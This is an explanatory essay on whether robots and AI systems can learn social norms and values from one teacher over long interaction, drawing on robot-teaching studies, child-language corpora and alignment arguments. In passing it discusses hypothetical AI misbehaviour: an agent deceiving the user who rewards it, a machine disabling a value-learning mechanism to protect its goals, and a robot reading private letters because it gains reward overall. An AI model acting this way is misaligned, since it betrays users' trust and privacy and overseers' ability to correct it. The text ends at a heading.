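# Learning social norms from one teacher: evidence from robots taught over many sessions and from recordings of children

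## What it means to learn a norm from one teacher

A social norm is a rule about behaviour that enough members of a group follow and demand of one another. Children seem to learn many such rules from the few adults who look after them. Some researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence hold that a machine could learn norms, and perhaps values, in much the same way, through long interaction with one person or a few people. Others reply that this kind of teaching works only if the learner already has the right dispositions, or that no single teacher can pass on a norm, because it belongs to a group. The two sides disagree partly about facts, such as how much teaching a learner gets, how well it interprets the teacher and whether what it learns lasts, and partly about what should count as having learned a norm.

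Suppose the owner of a new household robot tells it "Don't touch that" about a pan on the hob, a shelf of records and a pile of letters. The pan is hot, she wants the records kept in her own order, and the letters are addressed to her lodger. The robot keeps its gripper off all three, and she is satisfied. It might have learned a command, a preference, a norm or a value, and its behaviour that evening would be the same in each case.

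### Command, preference, norm, value

The owner's instruction about the pan was a command that applied only until the metal cooled. A robot that never touched the pan again would have misunderstood her. In *Robots Learning to Say 'No'*, Förster, Saunders and colleagues (2018) had to distinguish such commands from general rules when they coded the speech of people keeping a childlike humanoid robot away from forbidden objects. They counted an utterance as a prohibition if it served to stop what the robot was doing at that moment, and as a "disallowance" if it expressed a general negative rule, which a teacher can state whether or not the robot is reaching for anything. The wording often doesn't show which one the speaker meant, so a coder may have to watch the video.

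The order of the records is a preference, which is something one person wants whether or not anyone else expects it. The robot should respect it in this flat but has no reason to apply it in the neighbour's.

The letters are different because the owner is teaching something that most people around her would also insist on. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform or not to perform an action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow it (prevalence) and demand that others follow it too (normative demand). Queueing for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because nobody demands it of anyone else. Sanctions, meaning visible negative responses to a breach, often back up a norm, but the definition does not require them, so a rule that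 nobody ever had to enforce would still be a norm.

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, write a very similar definition as a list of five items:

N := ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D is the kind of rule, which some theorists treat as a scale from −1 for the strongest ban, through 0 for permission, to +1 for the strongest requirement. The subscript f is the force with which people demand it, and P is the prevalence, or how widely the community obeys the rule. When the owner says "Don't touch that", the robot learns the action and that it is banned, and perhaps some of the force, if it can tell a sharp voice from a mild one. It learns very little about the context, because the ban could cover these letters, all the lodger's belongings or all post everywhere. It learns nothing about the community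 or the prevalence. The owner could fill part of the gap by adding that nobody opens other people's post, which would give the robot some evidence, though only one person's report of what a group does.

The rule about post reflects a wider value, the lodger's privacy. A value is something an agent cares about across many situations and can use to judge cases that no rule covers. In a 2020 chapter, Malle and colleagues treat values as ideals, such as loyalty or honesty, that many different actions can serve, and suggest that norms are likely to express these ideals in particular settings. A robot that cared about the lodger's privacy would also not read aloud the message on his phone, even if nobody had mentioned phones to it.

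The 2019 paper sets a demanding standard for having a norm. According to Malle and colleagues, an agent represents a norm only if it knows that both conditions hold, and complies with it only if it tries to follow the rule because they hold. A robot that leaves the letters alone because its owner once scolded it does not meet this standard. Most of the learning systems that *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* reviews would also fail, because they learn which action is best in a context without representing any norm. They cannot explain what they have learned or recognise that two norms conflict. The 2020 chapter raises a related problem with reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to maximise a numerical reward. Without further distinctions built in, the system would treat the records and the letters alike, as things that reduce its reward.

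As long as nothing in the flat changes, an engineer could reasonably judge the robot by its conduct and ignore its reasons.

### What a teacher can supply

The owner has four ways of teaching. Instruction is telling the robot what to do or not to do. Evaluative feedback is approval or disapproval of something the robot has done or is about to do. A prohibition is any utterance or act meant to stop the robot. It can be physical; Förster's volunteers, for example, were told to push the robot's arm away. In a demonstration, the owner does the task herself while the robot watches.

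These methods differ greatly in how well they teach a rule like the one about letters. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* points out that people who comply with a ban usually give an onlooker nothing to see, so the owner could leave her lodger's post alone for a year without the robot finding anything to copy. Approval is scarce too, since hardly anyone is praised for standing in line or for not cheating in a test. Disapproval is more informative, and its strength suggests how seriously people take the rule, but it usually comes after somebody has broken the rule, so the robot would have to open a letter to learn this way. That leaves instruction, which the paper describes as the most direct evidence of a norm but rare in ordinary life.

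Demonstration has a further weakness when there is only one demonstrator. On a hot beach, many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only the queueing is a norm. An observer can infer this partly because people queue even though they would rather be served at once, and partly because they all queue in much the same way but eat their ice cream in different ways. A robot with only one person to watch cannot compare her with others to tell her habits from her community's rules.

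### How researchers study robots with teachers

Developmental robotics builds robots that acquire abilities gradually, by using their bodies and interacting with people, roughly as infants do. Researchers in the field tend to use the same experiment to study human development and to improve robots. Förster and colleagues, for example, hoped to understand how children come to use the word "no" and to inform the design of later language-learning machines. Much of the field's work on language concerns symbol grounding, which means linking words to what the robot senses and does.

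In a typical study, researchers recruit adults who don't know its purpose, ask them to talk to the robot as they would to a small child, and bring them back for several short sessions. In the experiment with the humanoid robot iCub, the robot started with an empty vocabulary for each teacher. Between sessions, the researchers processed the recorded speech and moved the "forbidden" marks, which only the teacher could see, to different objects. The set-up closely resembles the household case, but it is a poor test of it because the robot had no lasting rule about objects to learn.

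In many older studies of human teaching, volunteers believed they were teaching a robot, but a hidden operator controlled it and it did not learn. Researchers call this setup Wizard of Oz. Ayub, Mehta and colleagues (2023) criticize earlier work for using it in *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?*, and had their own volunteers teach object names to a robot that was actually learning them.

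*LEADOR* (2021) is a newer method for designing social robots together with people who know the job. An expert teaches the robot outside the laboratory, while it is dealing with the people it is meant to serve. This is a form of interactive machine learning, training in which a person corrects and guides a system while it is in use. *In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert for Real World Socially Assistive Robot* (Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2020) describes a fitness instructor teaching a robot gym coach this way. He could trigger an action himself, or accept or refuse one that the robot proposed. The software scored the actions he triggered or accepted as 1, those he refused as −1, and those he let through without responding as 0.

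### How researchers record children

The evidence about children comes largely from longitudinal corpora, which are transcribed recordings of the same child made repeatedly over months or years. The main public archive is CHILDES, which Brian MacWhinney and Catherine Snow created in 1984. *Four Decades of Open Language Science* (Kempe, Brooks and Gillis, 2024) reports that it has 436 accessible corpora, with about 74 million words of talk by 16,382 children and their caregivers.

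Most of the recording in the longitudinal studies happens at home. Lieven and Behrens (2012), in *Dense Sampling*, describe families who ran the equipment themselves, often for half an hour in the morning and half an hour in the afternoon because a full hour exhausted a two-year-old. For part of *MPI EVA Manchester*, a more recent corpus in TalkBank (the repository that includes CHILDES), the child wore a microphone on a specially made waistcoat, and in intensive periods the family recorded for an hour a day, five times a week. A transcriber then types out the speech, one utterance to a line, with a code for the speaker. Extra lines underneath can describe gestures and actions if the researchers wanted them. CHILDES (2023) estimated that transcription takes about four times as long as the recording, even with automatic speech recognition.

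The biggest gap is therefore the hours that nobody recorded. Lieven and Behrens estimate that most longitudinal corpora capture 1–2% of a child's speech, and dense ones 7–15%. Whether a sample catches something depends on how often it happens and how densely one records, the two quantities at the centre of Tomasello and Stahl's analysis in *Sampling children's spontaneous speech* (2004). If a corpus also captured 1–2% of a parent's speech, a remark the parent made once a day would appear about four to seven times in a year of transcripts, and one made once a month would probably not appear at all.

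The recorded hours also don't represent the unrecorded ones. The dense-corpus families switched off the television, avoided noisy activities and mostly recorded play between the child and one or two familiar people. They could also withhold any recording they felt uncomfortable making public, which might well include a family argument over a broken rule. Other corpora have different biases. TalkBank's *CHILDES English Fernald-Marchman-Bang FMB_home Corpus* contains six stretches of about ten minutes for each family, taken from the periods of daylong recordings with the most speech to the child. This selection misses silent corrections in quieter hours, such as a parent moving a child's hand away from the stove.

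Transcripts can also leave the speaker's tone unclear. Kempe and colleagues print a conversation from 1980 in which a father watches a boy called Mark making a pie of his breakfast. The father asks whether it isn't nice and calls it "a beautiful mess". A moment later his son Ross, aged two and a half, says that it is not nice. Read literally, the father praised the mess and Ross contradicted him, but if the father was being ironic, Ross understood him. Audio of that conversation exists, so a listener could decide. However, only 42.0% of the corpora have audio, and 11.7% have video. TalkBank notes that the team that recorded a boy called Thomas for one large corpus filmed 73 of the sessions but did not get permission to deposit the films, so the gestures are missing from the corpus. For Sarah, a working-class American child whom the psychologist Roger Brown's team followed in the 1960s, TalkBank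 lists the recordings as no longer available. Researchers have since searched her transcripts for moral talk. *Portraits of Early Moral Sensibility in Two Children's Everyday Conversations* (Cole Wright and Bartsch, 2008), for example, examines hers and those of a boy called Abe.

### Four senses of robustness

Suppose the robot has left the letters alone for a month. Whether it has learned anything robust depends on which change comes next.

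The robot may go to a new place, such as the house of its owner's mother. Most norms are local, so robustness here cannot mean applying every rule everywhere. When Malle and colleagues asked people which actions everyday scenes called for, 95% of the norms they named applied to only one scene. Bans seem to apply across scenes more often. In the 2020 study, 80 people had a minute per picture to type what one is supposed to do, or not allowed to do, in scenes such as a library or a beach. Among the ten most common answers for each of eight scenes, 70 of 80 requirements were unique to their scene, compared with 37 of 80 bans. A robot therefore has somewhat better grounds for applying a ban in the next house than a requirement, but it still has to work out which of its bans are about post and which are about one particular table.

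A guest the robot has never met might ask it to bring over the records and then to open one of the letters. If the robot has sorted its lessons correctly, it will check with the owner about the records, because they are her business, and will expect the guest to accept the rule about letters too.

Time may pass between learning a norm and having to follow it. One of the two learning programs that Ayub and colleagues used trained only on the objects from the latest session and lost the earlier ones, a well-known fault of neural networks called catastrophic forgetting. A robot with that fault that was taught not to open the post could obey perfectly on Monday but open it on Friday, after a few days of lessons about something else.

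Obedience while the owner is out is the hardest of the four to test, because a researcher usually has to be there to see it. Towards the end of the gym study, the robot coach led 28 sessions without any intervention, but the team had employed the instructor to observe or facilitate every session. Those sessions show what the robot does when its teacher stops correcting it, rather than when its teacher is absent. The difference hardly matters for a machine that cannot detect whether anyone is watching, but it matters a good deal for a child or for a robot that can notice an empty room.

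### What "long-term" has meant

Researchers apply words like "long-term" and "longitudinal" to very different amounts of contact.

| Learner | Source | Teacher and subject | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCub humanoid | Förster and colleagues | Ten adults, each teaching separately; words for objects, with some objects forbidden | Five sessions of about five minutes per teacher |
| Fetch robot with one arm | Ayub and colleagues | Forty adults, each teaching separately; names of 25 objects | Five sessions of 20 to 30 minutes per teacher |
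| Pepper robot as gym coach | Winkle and colleagues | One fitness instructor; how to instruct and encourage runners | Eleven weeks of gym sessions |
| Sarah | TalkBank | Her family; everyday life | Years of family life, sampled in 139 transcripts from age 2 years 3 months to 5 years 1 month |

These exposures are not comparable, and length is only one reason. Each iCub teacher had about 25 minutes in total with the robot, 15 of them with forbidden objects on the table, and each teacher of object names had between 100 and 150 minutes. Those minutes were all the teaching the robots got. Sarah's transcripts cover only a small part of the teaching she received, so counting their hours would show how much the researchers recorded rather than how much she was taught. Of the three robots, the gym coach had by far the most teaching, with 151 training sessions by the count in Winkle's thesis, but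 these were spread over ten runners, and the instructor taught it how to treat each of them.

The learners also started with different amounts of prior knowledge. The iCub began with no words, and the gym coach with no policy for choosing its actions, although its designers and the instructor had already decided which actions it could take and what it could sense. Sarah was two years and three months old at the first transcript, and no archive contains a record of what her family had taught her by then.

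## The case that long interaction can teach norms and values

Nobody gave Sarah a list of rules. By the age of five, when her transcripts end, a child usually knows that she mustn't hit people, has to wait her turn and can't take home a friend's toy, and most of the people who could have taught her this live in her house. The case for teaching machines in the same way has three premises:

1. Children acquire norms mainly through interaction with a few people.
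2. That interaction carries enough information for a learner to work out the norms.
3. A machine can use the same information.

If all three are true, a machine that spends long enough with a few people can learn their norms from them.

In this form the argument is fairly modest. It allows that children may have dispositions that help them make sense of what people tell them, and engineers could build similar dispositions into a machine. It also allows that moral instruction may be only occasional. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, point out that people rarely spell out the full scope of a rule outside the law, yet children as young as three can pick up a new rule from a single episode. The second premise therefore has to mean that children learn a good deal from a few remarks.

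The argument so far is only about norms. To extend it to values, its supporters have to add that a learner who has picked up enough rules will come to care about what the rules protect. This claim is the least developed part of the case.

### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that engineers write a program to simulate a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educate it. He supposed that a child's brain resembled a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that the mechanism was so slight that it would be easy to program. He expected, as a first approximation, that educating the program would take about as much work as educating a human child.

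Turing was writing about intelligence in general, but his proposal contains all three premises in outline. He also saw a difficulty with the second premise, that interaction carries enough information. He observed that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. In his example, a child who had to learn a poem by guessing its words, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. He concluded that the machine needed other channels, such as a language for giving it orders, but not a child's eyes and ears. As KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game* recounts, he cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to argue that education is possible wherever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

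### A robot that needs company

Turing left open what should count as a reward. The roboticists Matthias Rolf, Nigel Crook and Jochen Steil offered an answer in *From Social Interaction to Ethical AI* (2018), a research plan for developmental robotics. They aimed for behaviour that the people around a robot would find socially acceptable, rather than an ideal morality.

The plan starts by giving the robot a need for social contact, which it has to satisfy much as it has to keep its battery charged. The robot can then learn from people's ordinary reactions. People talk to a robot they find pleasant and turn away from one that behaves badly, which deprives it of the contact it needs. If the lodger found the household robot going through his letters, he might refuse to speak to it for the rest of the evening, and nobody would have to score the robot's behaviour.

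Like other disapproval, this comes only after a breach. That may be tolerable for letters, but nobody can let a robot learn by trial that it shouldn't push people down the stairs. For acts too harmful to try, Rolf, Crook and Steil rely on language. Somebody tells the robot about the act, and the robot has to connect the words with something it has never done. This is demanding, because the robot must understand a good deal of language before the most important lessons can begin.

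They also warn of a fault in the reward itself. A standard reinforcement learner adds its rewards together, so enough good behaviour can outweigh harm. Suppose that by reading the lodger's letters the robot loses 10 units of contact with him, but picks up gossip that earns it 12 units of lively conversation with the owner. The robot gains 2 units overall, so it will keep reading them. People don't treat norms this way. A guest may not open his host's post just because he is good company. Changing the numbers would only change how much good behaviour it takes to outweigh the harm. To remove the fault, designers would have to keep some harms out of the sum altogether, and the robot would then need some way of learning which harms those are.

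Loss of contact is also an ambiguous signal. The lodger may be silent because he is tired, and if he never notices the torn envelope, the robot loses no contact with him.

### Teaching as a shared game

A robot with a need of its own can satisfy it at other people's expense. The assistance game is a mathematical model that removes this conflict by definition. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game in which a human and a robot receive exactly the same reward, but only the human knows what produces it:

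M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is now the set of possible states of the world, and Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot. T gives the probability of each next state after both have acted. Θ is the set of possible descriptions of what the human wants, of which θ is the true one. The reward function R turns a state, the two actions and θ into a number. P₀ gives the probability of each starting state and each θ before play begins, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

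The human sees θ at the start, but the robot never does. On each turn, both see the state, act, observe what the other did and receive the same reward. The robot knows P₀, so it begins with some idea of what people are likely to want and revises it as it watches. It does not adopt the human's desires as its own, so a robot that sees its owner making coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee without starting to want coffee itself.

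Because the reward is shared, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although neither teaching nor learning is written into the model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her own turn is worth 0.02 less, but the robot can tell that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

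This adds to the second premise. A teacher who is trying to be understood gives the learner more information than a person going about her life, and a learner that knows she is teaching can draw stronger conclusions from what she does. In grid simulations with 500 randomly chosen sets of rewards, demonstrations designed to teach left the robot with a better estimate of the reward than demonstrations that simply earned as much as possible. An algorithm played the human, however, so the result shows what a good teacher would do but not whether people do it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their method for finding the best pair of strategies assumes that someone can program both players, which is impossible when one of them is a person.

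Later work has made the games much bigger without changing this basic structure. Earlier studies used about ten possible reward settings or fewer, with goals such as collecting lemons, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still gives the human full knowledge of the objective and gives both players the same prior. It also stresses that what the robot learns from an action depends on the human's whole strategy. For example, a sharp "no" is much stronger evidence from an owner who rarely raises her voice than from one who often shouts, so the robot has to know how its teacher behaves before it can learn much from her.

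An assistance game teaches the robot one person's θ. If the owner wants her robot to respect the lodger's privacy, it will, but only as one more of her preferences, like the order of her records. If she wants to know what is in his letters, it will help her find out. Adding more people does not solve this if the robot maximises the total of their payoffs, because that total is still a sum of preferences and does not represent what people demand of one another. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that acts for several humans with differing payoffs, and finds that each person may also gain by misleading the robot about what he or she wants. In the simplest version of the game, people first show their preferences by choosing among options, and the robot then maximises the total of everyone's payoffs. To mislead the robot, a person has to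 choose a worse option, which reduces the temptation to do it.

### Rewards from experience

In an assistance game, the human knows the reward from the start. Silver and Sutton propose in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a system could instead work out its reward over a long period of use. They argue that systems trained on human data will be limited by human knowledge, and that future agents should learn mostly from the results of their own actions. Such an agent would learn from a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas most language models in 2025 carried little or nothing over from one conversation to the next.

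Its rewards would be "grounded", meaning that they come from the consequences of its actions. A person who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty is part of the environment, so her report is a grounded reward, whereas an expert who scores the recipe is prejudging the result. In the flat, the lodger's reaction to finding his letter open would count for more than a rater's opinion of the robot's plan to open it. Children find out what other people mind in a similar way.

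The proposal has two levels. At the lower level, the agent maximises a reward that a neural network computes from signals in the world. For a user who wants to get fitter, these might be heart rate, sleep and steps taken. At the upper level, the user's feedback adjusts the network to choose and combine signals in ways that satisfy her. A small amount of human feedback could thus direct a large amount of learning that the agent does alone. Silver and Sutton expect this to help with safety, since an agent could notice that its behaviour was causing concern or distress and change it, and people could gradually correct a badly chosen reward before it did serious damage. They add that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods. Critics reply that an agent rewarded for satisfying its user would have a reason to deceive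 her.

Even without deception, the proposal has a gap as an account of learning norms. Heart rate and exam results are easy to measure, but no instrument detects that somebody has jumped a queue. The only signal is an objection from other people who noticed. Nearly all the teaching would therefore have to happen at the upper level, and whether the agent could learn a lot from a little feedback, as promised, would depend on how much it could infer from each objection.

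Microsoft makes a similar claim for Experiential Reinforcement Learning, a training method in which an agent reflects on why a conversation went wrong, tries again and retains the lesson. Microsoft suggests that agents could use it to learn social rules "the way people do, through experience". In its example, an agent discovers that one user likes short answers and another likes detailed reasoning. These are individual preferences, and an agent could learn many of them without learning any norms.

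### How a few violations can reveal a rule

In *Rational Rules*, the philosopher Shaun Nichols gives the most exact account of how a learner could infer a norm from a few objections. He argues that people acquire much of their moral system by general-purpose statistical inference, with no inborn moral grammar. He doubts that they learn most rules through punishment, as a rat learns to avoid the electrified corner of a cage. According to May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, his reason is that parents can simply tell a child the rule, and it would be cruel to make her discover it by being punished. May thinks this draws too sharp a contrast between instruction and learning from punishment. Parents forbid lying but seldom list the exceptions, and a child may well learn about white lies by seeing that nobody gets punished for them.

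However the learner gets the rule, it has to work out how far the rule extends. Nichols's main tool for this is the size principle, by which each new example adds the most support to the rule that covers the fewest cases while still fitting the evidence. May illustrates it with dice. A friend picks one die from a set with between six and ten sides and rolls it twelve times without getting more than five. Any of the dice could have produced those rolls, but the six-sided die is about 459 times as likely to have done so as the ten-sided one.

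Now suppose that the household robot is considering two rules. The narrow rule forbids three acts, namely opening the lodger's letters, reading them and throwing them away. The broad rule forbids those three and nine other things that someone could do with his belongings, such as moving his shoes or borrowing his charger, which makes twelve. During the month the owner objects to four violations, and all four involve the letters. Partington and colleagues write the probability of the evidence D, if a given rule h is the true one, as

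P(D | h) = (1 / size(h))ⁿ

where n is the number of violations. For the narrow rule this is (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81. For the broad rule it is (1/12)⁴, or 1 in 20,736. The evidence therefore favours the narrow rule by 4⁴, or 256 to 1. Put less formally, if the owner had minded about all twelve acts, it would be a strange coincidence that she only ever complained about the letters.

The calculation assumes that the violations are a random sample of what the rule forbids. If the lodger keeps everything except his post locked in his room, the owner will complain only about letters whichever rule she has in mind, so the four complaints don't help the robot decide between the rules. The result also depends on the robot's prior, because the ratio of 256 to 1 multiplies whatever odds it started with. If the robot began by thinking the broad rule a thousand times as likely as the narrow one, it should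 still think it about four times as likely at the end of the month.

Nichols applies the same reasoning to several features of ordinary morality. A child who hears adults object only when somebody breaks a promise could infer either that she must keep her own promises or that she must also stop other people from breaking theirs. The first rule covers fewer cases, so she should favour it. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues tested this idea by teaching people new rules from examples. According to the commentary *Learning social rules* (2016), people who had seen only examples of harmful acts did not extend the rule to someone who failed to prevent the same harm. They did so only when the examples included such failures.

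One example was enough for this. The size principle can't easily explain that, since a single violation in the letters case would give odds of only 4 to 1. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) suggests that people have learned from earlier rules that most rules concern what one does, and expect a new one to be the same. If so, part of the prior also comes from experience. That would favour long interaction over short, because each rule a learner masters would make the next one easier to learn.

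Partington and colleagues tested the size principle directly. They showed 480 adults an island where two invented groups lived. Participants saw four individuals, all from one group, marked as breaking a rule, and had to judge who else was breaking it. Under the size principle, the four are strong evidence for a rule covering only their group if that group makes up 20% of the island, and much weaker evidence if it makes up 80%. Adults limited the rule to the one group in 54% of trials in the first case and 43% in the second. Seven- and eight-year-olds did so in 33% and 18%. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everybody regardless of group size, although the rules they gave in their own words were somewhat more sensitive to it.

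The direction of the results supports Nichols, at least for adults and older children, but the effect is too small to suggest that people rely on the evidence alone. When the offenders came from the small group, a learner with no initial leaning would have extended the rule to the other group about 0.1% of the time. Adults did so 28% of the time and children 52%. Both seem to start by assuming that rules apply widely. Partington and colleagues note that some such assumption is unavoidable, because a learner guided only by the size principle would always prefer the narrowest rule and end up applying it only to the examples it had seen. The results for five-year-olds also make it harder to explain early learning with the size principle, since children already know many rules by that age.

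The same tendency towards narrow rules makes it harder to get from norms to values. With every complaint about letters, the robot becomes more confident that the rule is about letters. Nichols also holds that people learn to treat anything not forbidden as permitted, and a robot that learned this too would conclude that it may read the messages on the lodger's phone. To hold back, it would have to ask what the rule about letters is for. *Learning social rules* objects to the whole approach on these grounds, arguing that one can learn a rule without understanding its purpose well enough to extend or improve it. May similarly argues that adults often change their moral views by noticing an inconsistency. He cites Americans who had come to respect a gay son or daughter and then could not justify rejecting other gay people. Nothing rules out a machine that reasons this way, but such reasoning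 is different from counting violations, and the machine would need to care about the answer.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

Recordings of families at home are the best test of the second premise because they show how often caregivers say anything from which a child could infer a norm. They also bear on the first premise. If the adults at home say very little about rules, children must be getting their norms from other people or supplying much of the content themselves. Arguments that a norm belongs to a group, and that a few people are therefore not enough, challenge the first premise more directly.

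Studies of robots that learned from one teacher over repeated sessions test whether a machine can use the information, and so do studies of how accurately learners recognize approval, prohibition and tone of voice. Language models provide less clear evidence, because a model that follows a norm after a few corrections may have already learned it from its training text. Whether learned norms last matters to the first premise when the learners are children and to the third when they are machines. May points out that if machines did not learn moral rules under the conditions in which children do, that would be evidence against Nichols's account of how children learn them.

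## The case that the learner must bring the right dispositions

A lizard living in Sarah's house for three years would have heard the same conversations she did and learned no norms from them. Critics of the plan to raise machines like children argue from such cases that upbringing works on a child because of what the child already is, and that a machine can get no more from the same upbringing than its design allows.

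The weak version of this claim, that every learner needs some starting assumptions, is almost beyond dispute. Even Turing, who compared a child's brain to a notebook with lots of blank sheets, thought it came with a little mechanism. The stronger claim is that the necessary dispositions are specific to social life and hard to build, so a general learning system will lack them unless someone deliberately puts them in. If that is right, a machine could spend years with a good teacher and still not learn what a child learns.

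### Distinctions that nobody taught

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little speech, and too little correction, to work out the grammar of their language without innate help. The philosophers Susan Dwyer and John Mikhail carried this argument over to morality, where it is known as the poverty of the moral stimulus:

1. Young children draw certain moral distinctions reliably.
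2. To learn these distinctions from experience alone, they would need instruction or examples that mark them.
3. Their caregivers supply little or nothing of the kind.
4. Something other than experience must therefore supply the distinctions.

Dwyer's main example is the difference between moral and conventional rules. By about the age of three, children treat hitting as more serious than a breach of table manners. They also tend to think that hitting is wrong everywhere, even if the adult in charge permits it. Yet parents forbid both, often in the same words. Mikhail's more intricate example is that most people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wrong to stop it by pushing a man into its path. This judgement requires them to distinguish a means from a side effect and to recognise the push as a wrong in itself, and hardly any parents explain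 this to their children.

Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) identify the "something other than experience" as an innate moral faculty, which produces judgements from the causes and consequences of actions. They model their research on linguistics, as do Dwyer, Huebner and Hauser in *The Linguistic Analogy*, which borrows the distinction between competence, or what a person knows, and performance, or what she does with that knowledge when she is tired or distracted. This distinction lets a researcher say that a child knows a rule she sometimes breaks. It also makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher can always dismiss an answer that doesn't fit the theory as a slip. The argument for an innate faculty still has defenders, including Mahlmann (2023) in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*.

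Empiricists, who think children learn norms mostly from experience, reply that the input is richer than the third premise assumes. A father who says "Look, she's crying" after a slap and "We don't do that at the table" after a thrown spoon has given two different kinds of reason without mentioning the distinction. His tone and the other child's reaction probably differ too. Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate?*, finds the evidence for innateness unpersuasive. Nichols's statistical theory challenges the second premise instead, since a learner who reasons well from a few examples needs less instruction. Finding out how much caregivers actually say requires counting, because invented examples like the father's can't establish it.

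Even if all the premises are true, they don't establish that children have a moral faculty. Whatever children add to their input could be general, such as an interest in other people's distress or a habit of asking what somebody intended. Rex and Abrantes (2016), in *Moral Nativism*, find little evidence that moral judgement follows the linguists' model of "principles and parameters", in which everyone is born with the same rules and the local culture only adjusts some settings. But they think the ease with which people learn suggests that the brain is somehow prepared. This intermediate position seems the most reasonable on this evidence, but it doesn't specify what an engineer would need to build. Any capable learner might already have a general preparation, whereas an engineer would have to build in a set of moral rules.

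### The lever and the machinery

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Detached Lever Fallacy*, applied similar reasoning to machines. The title comes from a television show in which the heroes find a lever that makes a captured alien ship dematerialise. The captain pries it off and carries it home, and his own ship can then dematerialise too. Yudkowsky thinks that people who hope to make a machine kind by giving it kind parents are making the captain's mistake. Like the lever, parents' words and acts work only when connected to the right machinery. That machinery is in the child, and nobody notices it because it is always there.

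His argument rests on a point from evolutionary biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic complexity than one that always has a thick coat, because it also needs a way to sense the cold and grow fur in response. An onlooker may still credit the weather for the coat. Similarly, a child who becomes kind in response to kindness needs everything that being kind requires, plus something that makes her kindness depend on how others treat her.

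Children do not always copy what they are exposed to, either. When they grow up among adults who speak a makeshift mixture of languages, they develop a creole with a regular grammar that the adults' speech lacked. Yudkowsky adds that decades of Soviet indoctrination did not produce selfless workers, because no known upbringing turns a human child into one. He also imagines a machine that only maximises the number of paperclips. If loving parents raised it for years, he argues, it would learn more about parents but still maximise paperclips.

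He concludes that it would be easier to program unconditional niceness than niceness that depends on a good upbringing. That is doubtful for norms, because they differ between communities. A coat is a single response, but a designer building in norms unconditionally would have to list them all. A mechanism that acquires norms from its upbringing would be more complex, but the designer would have to specify much less content. He also pictures programmers writing a machine's responses line by line, whereas engineers now get most of a system's responses from training. Neither objection shows that a kind upbringing would make a paperclip maximiser nice, because training still needs an objective, and a kind teacher does not determine what it is.

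### Where acquired values come from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives experience a larger role. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence* (2014), lists "associative value accretion" among the methods he considers for giving a machine values. This method imitates how people seem to acquire theirs. A person starts life with a few simple preferences, such as an aversion to pain, and with dispositions to form new ones in response to her experiences. Much of the content of her adult values then comes from those experiences, and it can exceed what her genes could have stored.

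The learner still needs innate dispositions, because experience alone does not determine what she comes to care about. Someone who comes to care about a friend's well-being for its own sake has to learn what a person is and what well-being is. She also learns what a flowerpot is, but she does not come to care about the well-being of flowerpots. Some innate mechanism attaches her concern to some concepts and not to others. Bostrom's simplest model is a newly hatched chick, whose genes make it attach itself to the first suitable moving object it sees, while its experience determines which object that is.

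Bostrom doubts that engineers could copy the human mechanism, because evolution took a very long time to produce it and probably fitted it closely to the human brain. He leaves open whether they could design an artificial substitute. Even if they could, a machine that already has goals may switch the substitute off to protect them. The designers would want this to happen after the machine had acquired the right values and before it acquired any wrong ones.

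The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose reply the same guide reprints, thinks Bostrom has made an easy problem look hard. He argues that a machine clever enough to manipulate people would need to understand what they consider moral, and he sees no technical obstacle to making it act on that understanding. He suggests naming a group of admirable people, all dead so that the machine can't change their minds, and instructing it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

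Davis is probably right about understanding, but Bostrom's difficulty concerns motivation. A con artist understands what his victims consider fair and cheats them anyway. Davis's instruction would work on a machine that already wanted to obey the spirit of its instructions, but that desire is the disposition in question. In an essay published by the technology think tank IEET, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel also expects a suitably raised machine to grow up friendly. He points out that such a machine is not an arbitrary intelligent mind, because people have raised it with a particular value system. That helps only if the machine adopts the values it is raised with, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom doubt.

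### Watching a queue without wanting to join it

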